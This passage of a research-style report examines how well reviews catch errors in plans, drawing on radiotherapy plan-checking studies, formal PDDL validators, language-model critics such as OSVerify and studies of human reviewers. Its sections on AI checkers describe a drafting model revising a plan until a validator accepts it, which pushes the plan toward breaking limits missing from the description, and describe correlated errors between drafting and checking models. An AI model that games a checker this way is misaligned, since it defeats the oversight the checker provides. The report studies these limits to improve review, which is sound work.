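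No study seems to have compared what one group finds by reading a set of plans with what another finds by exercising them. The cases suggest that the two methods catch different errors. A drill is better for finding equipment that doesn't work, people who don't know their jobs and timings that nobody can meet. Reading covers far more of the plan, including dangers nobody has chosen to rehearse, and takes less staff time. A day's exercise for 15 people uses 120 hours on one scenario. With the same 120 hours, two specialists could test the claims in one plan each, spending 60 hours per plan.

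The drills that take the least effort hardly need a scenario. If a plan has 100 telephone numbers, one person can call them all in a day. Such calls would have revealed that Peter Lutz was dead. In the Gulf, many companies relied on the same contractor, so one surprise visit to its boats tested part of every plan that named them. A reviewer reading a plan can also pick the claim that would do the most harm if it were false, such as 250,000 barrels a day, and ask the company to demonstrate a small part of it.

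A county can't rehearse a hazard mitigation plan this way, because widening a culvert takes years. But it can check the plan against the next flood. If the plan lists 40 houses as likely to flood and the water reaches 60 others, the county learns something no reviewer could have told it. Counties already have to revise their plans every five years, so FEMA could ask each one to compare its last list with the houses that flooded.

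## Radiotherapy plans, where the error rate of checking has been measured

Researchers have counted the errors that reviewers miss in radiotherapy plans, but nobody seems to have done so for spill plans, county hazard plans or brigade orders. About half of all cancer patients receive radiotherapy. Planning it is similar to a military staff's work in that software drafts much of a complicated plan, and a specialist has to check it before anyone acts on it. Hospitals record many of the errors that reviewers miss, and some researchers have planted errors in plans, so they know how many there were to find.

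### What a treatment plan contains

A radiation oncologist, the doctor in charge, outlines the tumour on a CT scan and prescribes the dose, measured in grays, and the number of sessions. Organs move a little between sessions, so the planner adds a margin of a few millimetres around the outline, and this enlarged outline is the target. The planner uses software to find beam angles, shapes and strengths that deliver the prescribed dose to the target and spare nearby organs. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* (2018) cites an estimate of about 270 steps from first consultation to treatment, about 100 of them in planning.

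A medical physicist reviews the finished plan. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) sets the American profession's minimum standard for this review. Among other things, the physicist confirms that the planner used the right scan, that the dose matches the prescription, and that a second calculation of the dose agrees within 5%. Most of these checks test for consistency or against known limits. The physicist should query a prescription that looks obviously wrong, but only the doctor can judge whether it suits the patient.

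Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT*, asked eight physicists to estimate how long a full review of a complex plan would take them. The median estimate was 50 minutes for a 44-item draft of the minimum standard and 73 minutes for a list of more than 150 items. Estimates for the shorter list ranged from 9 to 67 minutes, so physicists who complete the same checklist may be doing very different amounts of checking.

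Schofield, Conroy and colleagues (2023), in *AAPM task group report 275.S*, analysed a survey of 1,370 physicists in the United States and Canada. Those who said staff at their workplace could always discuss errors openly were more likely to carry out most of the checks linked to the greatest risks.

### How many errors physicists find

Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, planted 17 errors in six mock patient charts and had eight physicists review the charts as usual. At least six physicists saw each chart, which gave them 113 chances to find an error, and they succeeded in 67% of them. Because there were only 17 different errors, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Some later papers incorrectly describe the result as 67% of 113 errors.

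The physicists noticed 92% of the time when the planned dose differed from the prescription, but none noticed when a plan used the wrong CT scan. The published margin of error implies that only six physicists encountered the wrong scan, so the true detection rate could be as high as 39%, which would still be poor for such a serious fault.

Physicists may do worse in ordinary work than when researchers are watching. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors in radiation therapy*, studied three years of potentially severe near misses at one institution. Physicists had reviewed 125 plans or charts containing an error they could have detected, and they caught it in 47 (38%). The true rate could be higher, because staff may fix an error on the spot without reporting it, or lower, because the records leave out errors that nobody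 found.

Two other figures that often appear beside these, 63% and 97%, are upper limits on the share of errors that checks would catch. They count every error a check could have revealed, whether or not the person doing it would have noticed. Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012), in *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)*, reviewed incidents reported by staff at two clinics and judged which of 15 common checks could have revealed each one. The physicist's review could have revealed 63%, and no other single check reached 50%. Seven checks together could have revealed 97%, and adding more did not help.

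### The arithmetic of layered checks

If several checks are independent of one another, an error gets through only when all of them miss it. The combined detection rate D is therefore 1 minus the product of the miss rates:

D = 1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

Here d₁ is the detection rate of the first check, d₂ that of the second, and so on. Two physicists who each find 67% of errors would together miss 11% (0.33 × 0.33) and find 89%. A third would raise the share found to 96%.

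But physicists with the same training tend to miss the same things, as targeting staff do when they share a database. Gopan and colleagues published detection rates of 93%, 92%, 85%, 38% and 0% for five kinds of planted error. If all five were equally common, one physicist would find 62% of the errors on average. The table compares the formula's prediction from that average with the result of using a separate rate for each kind of error.

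| Physicists reviewing each plan | Predicted from the average rate | Worked out for each kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 85% | 72% |
| 3 | 94% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 78% |

However many physicists review the plan, they catch at most 80% of the five errors, because none of them notices the wrong scan. These errors were among the easiest and hardest in the test, so the gap is probably smaller in a real clinic.

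Adding a different kind of check would catch more errors than having another physicist review the plan. In an earlier analysis, *A Quantification of the Effectiveness of Standard QA Measures*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2011) judged that measuring the radiation during treatment could have revealed 83% of 250 near misses, while the usual test of a complex plan before treatment could have revealed almost none. That test confirms that the machine can deliver the plan as written, so it rarely reveals errors in the plan itself.

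The 97% figure for seven checks already accounts for overlap between them, because Ford and colleagues counted incidents instead of multiplying rates, but it doesn't account for lapses, when a reviewer misses an error that the check could have revealed. On average, four of the 15 checks could have revealed a given serious incident. If each of those four worked only 38% of the time, as the physicist's review did in the near-miss records, and their lapses were independent, together they would catch about 85% of such incidents. Other reviewers also have lapses. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a study in which doctors reviewing one another's plans at group meetings missed 45% of the simulated errors.

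### Checklists for plans that software drafted

The physicists in these studies mostly reviewed plans that people had made with software. *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) instead used plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant, a program from the MD Anderson Cancer Center that outlines the organs and drafts the plan itself. The program is meant for clinics in poorer countries.

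Eight experienced physicists reviewed ten plans in their usual way. Five of the plans contained a planted error, and the physicists found 68% of these errors. Two weeks later, they reviewed ten more plans with a 90-item checklist and found 88% of the planted errors. Practice may explain part of the gain, because everyone used the checklist second.

Most of the physicists complained that the checklist was too long and that it repeated their normal checks. Nealon and colleagues cut it to 18 items, mainly about faults likely in automated plans, and tested it on trainees in a randomised trial. The six trainees who used it found 70% of the errors and the eight without it found 53%, but the difference could be due to chance. Some trainees assigned to the checklist also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. The trial can't show whether the short list works as well as the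 long one, because different people used them.

Experienced physicists noticed a wrongly scaled dose 25% of the time without the long checklist and 75% of the time with it, so they apparently knew how to recognise the error but had not thought to look for it. When a plan's coverage of the tumour area did not match the prescription, none of the trainees noticed without the short checklist, and only one of six noticed with it. A checklist can remind people to check the coverage, but they still need to know what good coverage looks like.

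Both groups were best at catching two errors specific to the software, which Nealon and colleagues attribute to the clear report the software produces with each plan. The officers who struggled to read CADET's long battle tables had no such report. Most reviewers spent less than half an hour on a plan, and they reported that the checklist added no time.

### A wrong margin in a plan that looks right

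Automation leaves a few steps to people, including entering the instructions. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?*, tested a prototype of the program's next version. An operator enters the prescription, the areas to treat and the margins, and the software does the rest.

The researchers made plans for 20 prostate patients and entered wrong values for five of them. The wrong values were a prescription of 66 grays instead of 60, and a margin of 3 millimetres all round instead of the 4 at the back and 6 everywhere else that the written directive called for. One patient's plan had both errors. Five physicists then reviewed all 20 plans. They had the directive but not the form on which the operator had entered the values, and nobody told them what the study was about.

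The five physicists found about 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never questioned a correct one. The figure is approximate because the paper lists two plans with wrong prescriptions but counts three in its results. The physicists did much worse on the margins. Two never commented on them and so missed all four errors. The other three found all four, but they also objected to 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans whose margins were correct. Rejecting every plan would also have caught all four errors, so catching them doesn't by itself show that a reviewer can tell wrong margins from correct ones.

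For the last ten plans, the researchers almost gave away the answer by adding "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to each target's name. With or without the labels, the same three physicists found every wrong margin and the other two found none. The three raised fewer false alarms with the labels, 13 in 24 chances instead of 18, but that may have been due to practice or a different set of patients. Court and colleagues concluded that the reviewers had paid little attention to the names, probably because they didn't expect to find margins there.

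The researchers then added a visual guide to the first ten plans, a second outline drawn 5 millimetres around the organ. It did not reduce the false alarms. Margins are hard to measure by hand because they extend in three dimensions, and two programs draw the same margin slightly differently. Court and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect agreement to within a millimetre, but at the back of the prostate the planted error was only one millimetre.

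The dose figures did not reveal the error to the physicists either. The directive required at least 57 grays to 98% of the prostate target. In the plans with wrong margins, the median figure was 59.0 grays, comfortably above the minimum. But the software had drawn the target too small, aimed the beams at it, and calculated the dose to that small target. The figure for the correct target was 56.2 grays, which fails. Checking the dose this way was circular, as was the airline pilots' comparison of the computer's routes.

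Anyone with the operator's form could have found the error in seconds by comparing a 3 with a 4 and a 6. The researchers withheld the form because they assumed that busy reviewers often don't look at such documents. That assumption seems realistic, given that only 29% of the trainees in the checklist study had gone through all their training material. But because the form was withheld, the experiment does not show how well physicists would do if their hospital made them read it.

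Court and colleagues think the best remedy is for the software to fill in each hospital's standard margins, followed by a warning whenever an operator changes one. They are adding both to the program but have not yet tested whether they work. The study included only five physicists from one hospital and four wrong margins. Still, two of the five never checked the margins, and a larger study is unlikely to find that physicists skip this check rarely enough to be safe.

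### Correcting a poor draft

Reviewers who notice a fault may repair only part of it. In a study in Essen, Germany, *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026), 13 physicians corrected target outlines that software had adapted to a new scan. Each physician corrected outlines from two competing programs for the same patients, in separate sessions and without knowing which program had drawn them. The researchers measured places where the two outlines differed by more than 5 millimetres.

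If the physicians had corrected everything fully, the program that started out worse should have ended up worse only about half the time. It ended up worse in 151 of 169 comparisons, or 89%. The physicians usually made larger changes to the bad outlines, so they weren't approving them blindly, but they didn't change them enough. A headquarters that buys a cheaper planning tool because "a human will fix it" should expect some of the difference in quality to remain after human review.

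### Programs that check the plan first

Many hospitals now use software to check plans for routine errors before a physicist reviews them. *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy* (Liu, Bush and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that planners at Stanford used to compare a plan with the prescription and other records. They fixed what it flagged before passing the plan on.

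In a trial with ten plans in each arm, physicists took an average of 21.7 minutes to check a plan without the program and 11.1 minutes with it. They found five errors in the plans without the program and one in the plans with it. If each error was in a different plan, a gap that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that only one error reached the physicists, but they counted only the errors the physicists found. Physicists who checked less carefully because the program had approved a plan would also finish sooner and find fewer errors. The researchers could have told whether this happened by planting errors in the plans, but not by testing more plans.

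Other records suggest that the program did remove errors. Over four months, plans failed 13.3% of its checks on the first run and 4.5% on the last, so planners were fixing problems. Across the department, reported planning errors fell from 16.1% of plans to 4.1%. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* (Xia, LaHurd and colleagues, 2020) reports the errors that radiation therapists, who operate the machines, found at their own check at the Cleveland Clinic. These fell from 3.4% of plans to 1.5% after the clinic introduced a similar program, and the most serious ones fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. The clinic also standardised its documents and revised its checklists during the six years studied, so the program can't explain the whole drop.

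*Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* (Covington, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that delays to patients' treatment at the University of Michigan fell by 60% after the introduction of an automated plan-checking tool, but physicists found as many errors as before. The researchers think the tool made errors easier to see, so physicists caught some that used to surface only when the patient arrived. A newer program, described in *Development and evaluation of an automated report-based chart checking tool in external beam radiotherapy* (2026), found errors in about 25% of charts until its developers added a check of the imaging instructions. The share then rose to about 55% because the program checked for more kinds of error, not because staff had become more careless.

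Even with these programs, people still have much to check. Gopan and colleagues estimated in 2016 that software could catch 29% of the errors that a physicist's review could detect at their own institution, and 64% of those in an international database. Programs can do more now, but comparing a plan with its prescription still won't reveal that the prescription is wrong.

### What carries over to military and emergency plans

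Physicists have several advantages over a military staff or a county office. Their directive defines a pass in grays. Radiation behaves the same way every day and, unlike an enemy, doesn't react to the plan. Prostate plans also look much alike. Even so, physicists without a checklist missed about a third of the planted errors. A headquarters would need good evidence to expect its reviewers to catch nearly every error in an unfamiliar plan when the criteria are words such as "acceptable".

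The hypothetical staff at the start of this report caught 86% of errors in three hours, assuming that reviewers find any error if they look long enough. The example of the wrong CT scan suggests that extra time doesn't help with some errors. If no reviewer thinks to ask which scan the planner used, they are no more likely to find the mistake in the third hour than in the first.

Checklists should transfer well to any field where people know how plans go wrong. The American physicists' association based its recommendations on a long list of possible failures and ranked 112 of them among the highest risks for a first review, according to Ford, Conroy and Dong, in *Task Group No. 275*. A brigade could start a shorter list from its own exercises, with items such as reversed phase lines and boundary names that do not appear in the division's order. The list would help less when an enemy uses a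 new tactic.

Errors like the margin error can also occur in military and civilian plans. Suppose a commander orders that no artillery shell may land within 600 metres of a hospital, and an officer types 300 into the planning software. Every target in the draft will be at least 300 metres from the hospital, and the software will report no violations because it checks against the number entered. A county official who enters a flood depth of three metres instead of five will get a list of shelters that all look dry. In both cases, before opening the draft, a reviewer should compare the values on the entry screen with the original order or forecast, because the finished plan may not show those values.

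False alarms also matter more in a headquarters than they did in the experiment. A physicist who wrongly queries 14 plans out of 16 wastes some of their colleagues' time, but if a staff officer did the same during a battle, people would soon stop waiting for the review.

Radiotherapy's quick feedback is harder to reproduce in other fields. Therapists discover some planning errors as soon as they try to position the patient, so the clinic learns about them within days. Military staffs may wait years for a war to test their plans, and counties may wait as long for a flood. Feedback in radiotherapy can be slow too. If a margin is too small, the only sign may be a cancer that returns years later, and nobody is likely to trace it to the margin. Serious errors are also rare. AAPM's *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review* explains that a physicist may check several plans before encountering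 one, so the association offers mock plans for practice.

Several of the seven checks behind the 97% figure, such as the weekly chart review, take place after treatment has begun. Because most patients receive their dose over many sessions, staff who find an error then can still correct the remaining sessions. A four-day evacuation can also be corrected while it is under way, but a check made after a missile has hit the wrong building can only help prevent the same mistake in later strikes.

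## Software that rejects bad drafts before people read them

Many hospitals use software to check a radiotherapy plan before a physicist reads it, and a headquarters that receives 80 drafts a day could do something similar with a formal validator or an AI critic. A formal validator goes through the plan one action at a time and tests each action against a written description of the world. It is exact, but it can't check anything the description leaves out. An AI critic, usually a language model, reviews the plan as a person would and can point out faults in any part of it, but its comments can be wrong.

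### Testing a plan one step at a time

Such a description is usually written in a language called PDDL, which *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes. One file lists the types of object and the possible actions, with the conditions each action needs and the changes it makes. A second file lists the objects in a particular problem, the starting situation and the goal. A program called VAL uses both files to check whether a plan is valid. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) adds a step-by-step simulation that finds the first step to go wrong.

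Suppose a truck has to take two crates from a depot to a village and come back. The truck weighs 12 tonnes empty and has 70 litres of fuel, and each crate weighs 5 tonnes. The short road uses 15 litres each way and crosses a bridge with an 18-tonne limit. The long road avoids the bridge but uses 60 litres.

A draft that loads both crates and takes the short road fails at the bridge, because the truck weighs 22 tonnes. A second draft goes out by the long road and back by the short one:

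| Step | Conditions | State before the step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load both crates | Truck at the depot | At the depot, 12 tonnes | Passes; truck now weighs 22 tonnes |
| Take the long road | At least 60 litres | 70 litres | Passes; 10 litres left |
| Unload both crates | Truck at the village | At the village, 22 tonnes | Passes; truck now weighs 12 tonnes |
| Return by the short road | At most 18 tonnes, at least 15 litres | 12 tonnes, 10 litres | Fails for lack of fuel |

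In a third draft, the truck makes two trips over the bridge, carrying one crate each time. The loaded truck weighs 17 tonnes, the four crossings use 60 litres, and the plan passes.

Checking a plan like this is much easier than finding one. A validator tests each action once, so doubling a plan's length roughly doubles the time it takes to check. A planner has to choose among the possible actions at every step. With ten choices per step, there are 100 two-step plans but 10 billion ten-step plans, and most of them fail. Planning programs can skip most of the bad ones, but they still fail on some hard problems. Corrêa and colleagues gave three of the best programs 30 minutes for each of 360 problems, and the strongest solved 234. The longest valid plan in their tests had 1,729 steps, which a validator can check one by one.

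These checks assume that the description is true. Suppose the long road crosses a culvert that can bear only 15 tonnes, and nobody entered the culvert in the files. With five more litres of fuel, the second draft would pass every test and send a 22-tonne truck over the culvert, because the validator would have no weight limit to check. To find an omission like this, somebody has to drive the road or ask someone who has.

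### Language models with a validator in the loop

Early studies found that language models planned badly. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) summarises this research, including PlanBench, a set of planning tests from 2023. A model's criticism of its own plan could make the plan worse, while feedback from a sound outside validator improved it.

The models in those studies are now obsolete. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, which was more than the best planning program solved. Gemini still solved 231 after the researchers replaced every meaningful name with random letters, so it wasn't just relying on familiar words. But it failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the original problems. VAL checked every plan, which a person would struggle to do for a plan of 200 steps.

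These tests accepted any plan that worked and left out timings and quantities such as fuel, so they don't cover even the truck problem. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic problems, including emergency response, written in ordinary language and each with a checklist of requirements. The strongest models available in May 2026 often failed to satisfy all the requirements at once, especially where one limit affected another. Newer models presumably do better.

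A validator can also help repair a draft. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a system that checks plans for robot tasks and reports impossible actions, unmet goals and safety violations. It makes simple repairs itself, such as adding a step to open a cupboard before the robot reaches into it, and returns the other problems to the language model. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) found that models in a text-based game repaired plans much better when the report listed the actions allowed at the point of failure. Reporting only where the plan had failed was not enough. For the truck, a useful report would show that it weighs 22 tonnes, that the bridge's limit is 18 tonnes and that the long road is open.

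Such a report would lead the model to route its next draft over the culvert. When a model keeps revising a plan until the validator accepts it, the plan tends to become less likely to break the limits in the description and more likely to break any that are missing from it. A plan that passed on the tenth attempt may therefore need a closer check against real conditions than one that passed on the first.

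### OSVerify and its limit on wrongful rejections

Military orders are mostly prose, and nobody has formally described everything in them, but an AI critic can read them as they are. The best-documented recent example is OSVerify, which Nie, Ye and colleagues built for mathematics, where AI now produces more candidate proofs than experts can read (*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, 2026).

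Its users first set a limit on wrongful rejections, for example 5% of valid candidates. Within that limit, the program tries to reject as many invalid candidates as possible. The researchers call this "one-sided" because the program only filters out candidates, and human experts decide which of the rest are correct.

OSVerify works in two stages. In the first, a language model looks for errors in the whole solution, then in each half, then in each quarter, always with the full text in its input. In the second, a model receives one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the solution. The program repeats this judgement 16 times for each proposed error, and rejects the solution if any single error gets enough votes. The idea is that judging a specific proposed error is easier than searching a long argument for one.

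Nie and colleagues compared this with asking the same model to judge the whole solution 16 times and counting the votes. The table gives the share of invalid solutions each method rejected, with wrongful rejections held to 5%. For the last column, they also trained the model that judges the proposed errors.

| Test | Voting on whole solutions | OSVerify | OSVerify with training |
|---|---|---|---|
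| Putnam competition problems | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify, mostly competition problems | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof research problems | 36% | 58% | 62% |

The researchers deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. But they picked the voting threshold that worked best on the solutions they were grading, which inflated the results for both methods. In a more realistic test, they set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions. The untrained OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid Putnam solutions (78%) and 2 of 50 valid ones (4%). With only 50 valid solutions, the true rate of wrongful rejection could be as high as 14%. If no wrongful rejections were allowed, this version could not reject any of the invalid Putnam solutions.

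OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI research papers it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions still held. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026), who helped develop OSVerify, describes another paper in which the program found an error that 12 rounds of review by newer AI models had missed. These cases show that OSVerify can find real faults in difficult work, but not what share of them it finds.

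Nobody has reported a test of OSVerify on operational plans, and its results may not carry over. A proof contains most of the evidence a reader needs to judge it, while a plan also depends on facts outside the document, such as the state of bridges and the enemy. OSVerify is also instructed to ignore small notation errors that a reader would correct. In the orders written at Fort Polk, an error that small in a boundary name could have led soldiers to fire on their own side. A brigade would have to redefine what counts as a serious error and then test the program again.

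That measurement requires drafts correctly labeled as valid or invalid. Experts had marked 42 of the Hard2Verify solutions as valid, but Nie and colleagues rechecked them and found that five were invalid.

### What a filter does to 1,000 drafts

Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 drafts, of which 300 are invalid. Its checker catches 90% of the invalid drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones:

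| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts received | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Rejected by the checker | 35 | 270 | 305 |
| Passed to reviewers | 665 | 30 | 695 |

The share of invalid drafts falls from 30% to 4.3%, but the amount of reading falls much less because most drafts were already valid. The invented staff, who had 18 minutes for each of their 80 drafts, would now have about 26 minutes for each remaining draft. At the rates from OSVerify's more realistic test, reviewers would receive 739 drafts, of which about 67 (9%) would be invalid.

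The benefit depends heavily on how many of the drafts are valid. OSVerify is meant for problems where valid solutions are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts were valid, an expert would read 100 drafts for each valid one without the filter and about 11 with it. If 97% were valid, as with the best tool in the Air Force's third contest, the filter would remove 27 bad drafts and about 48 good ones.

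Rejecting a sound draft hardly matters if the drafts are alternatives for one operation. But if they are evacuation plans for 80 villages, one for each, and 56 are sound, the checker would reject about three of the sound plans, and those villages would have to wait for new ones.

A catch rate of 90% can also mean that the checker always finds nine common kinds of fault and never finds a tenth. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food-aid payments using an AI that could not detect some kinds of error. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions met the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, compared with 27 if staff also did ordinary reviews of the rest.

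### Rare faults and human reviewers

If software rejects most bad drafts, reviewers will seldom see one, and people are bad at spotting rare things. In a visual search experiment cited in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, people found about 93% of targets when half the images contained one, but only about 70% when 1% of the images did.

Those rates give an estimate of how many invalid drafts get through. If reviewers read all 1,000 drafts and miss 7% of the 300 invalid ones, 21 get through. If the filter leaves 30 invalid drafts and reviewers' attention lapses so that they miss 30% of them, 9 get through, compared with 2 if they still missed only 7%. With a weaker filter that leaves 67 invalid drafts, a 30% miss rate would let 20 through, almost as many as with no filter. The real number should be lower, because the experiment cut the frequency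 of targets from 50% to 1%, while the weaker filter cuts the frequency of invalid drafts only from 30% to 9%.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn and cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also missed rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there.

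However, they became no worse at telling a target from a harmless object, so a reviewer who slows down may still see the fault. The experiments may also exaggerate the danger. The effect was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and staff officers seldom get such feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, possibly because journals are less likely to publish small studies that find nothing. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count doubtful cases as targets, which in plan review would mean rejecting sound plans.

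People in these experiments also looked at pictures, often for only a few seconds each. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, part of the effect can come from a habit of pressing the "absent" key too fast. That habit may not affect reviewers who have to write comments on a plan instead of pressing a key. Drifting attention is more likely to carry over to reading. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute to it most of the misses among 60 people who searched for common or rare targets.

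A little evidence comes from tasks closer to plan review. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people who supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task on which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that filtering has a drawback the picture experiments don't capture. A filter removes the obvious failures first, and those failures put reviewers on their guard. The walruses in BP's spill plan, for example, would have alerted a careful reader.

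People may also stop checking whatever the software appears to cover. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported an older experiment in which 33 students proofread a business letter. The better readers made 5 errors on average without a spelling and grammar checker and 16 with one. But physicists at the University of Michigan found as many errors after their hospital introduced an automated check as they had before.

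Checking less when errors are rare can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer of company accounts under rules that counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took nine look-ups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes divided by 600). The reviewer did check less when told that errors were rarer. Under those rules, a full check would not be worthwhile at the 4.3% error rate left by the filter above. If a missed error counted as 1,000 hours, as a strike on the wrong building surely would, a full check would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.045%.

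### When the drafter and the checker share a mistake

The faults that get past a filter are a biased sample, because it misses some kinds more often than others. If the filter resembles the model that wrote the drafts, it may miss exactly the faults that model tends to make.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models check answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The answers came from the same model, a related model or an unrelated one. Checking helped less when the two models were more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models. The newest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because many of them already do so while solving a problem.

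Buying the checker from another company can reduce the errors it shares with the drafting model, but the two may still make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but that accurate models also shared more errors with one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

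If two models each err on 8% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, so a second model used as a check would repeat about 60% of the first one's errors. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, because where the key is wrong, correct answers from both models are marked as errors.

Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If *n* AI judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, Hossain and colleagues estimate that they are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each. With a correlation of 0.21, the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, but a majority vote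 of the three leading models alone was correct slightly more often (93.3%, compared with 91.5% for the mixture). Using a different type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specially for grading and found that both types made mistakes in the same places.

None of these studies used military or emergency plans, so the overlap there is unknown. A formal validator avoids the problem as long as a person wrote its description. But writing descriptions is slow, so researchers are training language models to do it. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well models turn ordinary language into PDDL, and uses a planning program to confirm that the result runs. A description can run and still give the bridge a limit of 80 tonnes instead of 18. If the same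 model writes both the description and the plan, and misreads the limit both times, the validator will approve the plan.

### Whether machine checking can keep pace

One reason to rely on software is that it can check drafts as fast as AI writes them, whereas hiring reviewers adds capacity slowly. In *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, You, Cao and Gurevych (2026) want AI to produce evidence that people can inspect, and warn against training it to predict the score a human reviewer would give. A program trained that way would produce more verdicts without anyone checking more claims.

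In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. Liu reports that it ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading a line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. By contrast, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, about half had not been verified. According to Liu, three were withdrawn within days because of a sign error, and fourteen needed revision.

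The opposing view is that people still have to check whether the software tested the right thing. In mathematics, critics questioned whether the formal statement of OpenAI's computer-checked proof about the equations of fluid flow, which ran to about 230,000 lines, matched the problem that mathematicians had meant. A description of a port city is harder to check than a mathematical statement, which is usually short and doesn't change overnight, because the description has thousands of entries and some will be out of date by morning.

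The goals need checking too. The two-trip truck plan delivers both crates and leaves the truck at the depot, and the goal includes nothing else. If one crate holds insulin that a patient needs by noon, the plan may be useless, but the validator will still approve it.

Checking the facts behind a set of drafts can take less time than reviewing every draft. Suppose a staff has 80 alternative drafts for one operation, all dependent on the same 200 facts. At five minutes a fact, they could check the facts in about 17 hours, compared with 240 hours to review every draft at three hours each. They could also reuse most of the results the next day. The saving shrinks if the drafts concern 80 different villages, each with its own roads. One wrong entry can also spoil every draft, and checking the listed facts won't reveal a missing one, such as a culvert that nobody recorded.

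People may not be good at this new task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their answers, but were no more accurate.

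## Time quotas, second teams and planted errors

Software can reject some bad drafts, but people have to check the rest. A headquarters can give each reviewer more time, add a second reader, set up a team to argue against the plan, test reviewers with planted errors, or limit how many drafts they receive. The best evidence is about review time and comes from patent examiners.

### Patent examiners with half the time

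An examiner at the US Patent Office decides whether an invention is new and not obvious. This requires searching for "prior art", earlier patents and publications that describe the same thing or something similar. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application. The office allows more hours in complicated fields and cuts an examiner's allowance by roughly 10 to 15% with each promotion.

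Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to measure how having less time affects examiners' decisions. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after a promotion, because senior examiners may differ from junior ones in many other ways. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical field, so a newly promoted examiner should receive much the same mix of inventions as before.

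The hours in the table are for artificial intelligence, one of the fields with the largest time allowances. The other columns cover all fields and show, in percentage points, how far examiners' grant rates rose above their rates at grade 7.

| Pay grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate | Rise after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
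| 11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
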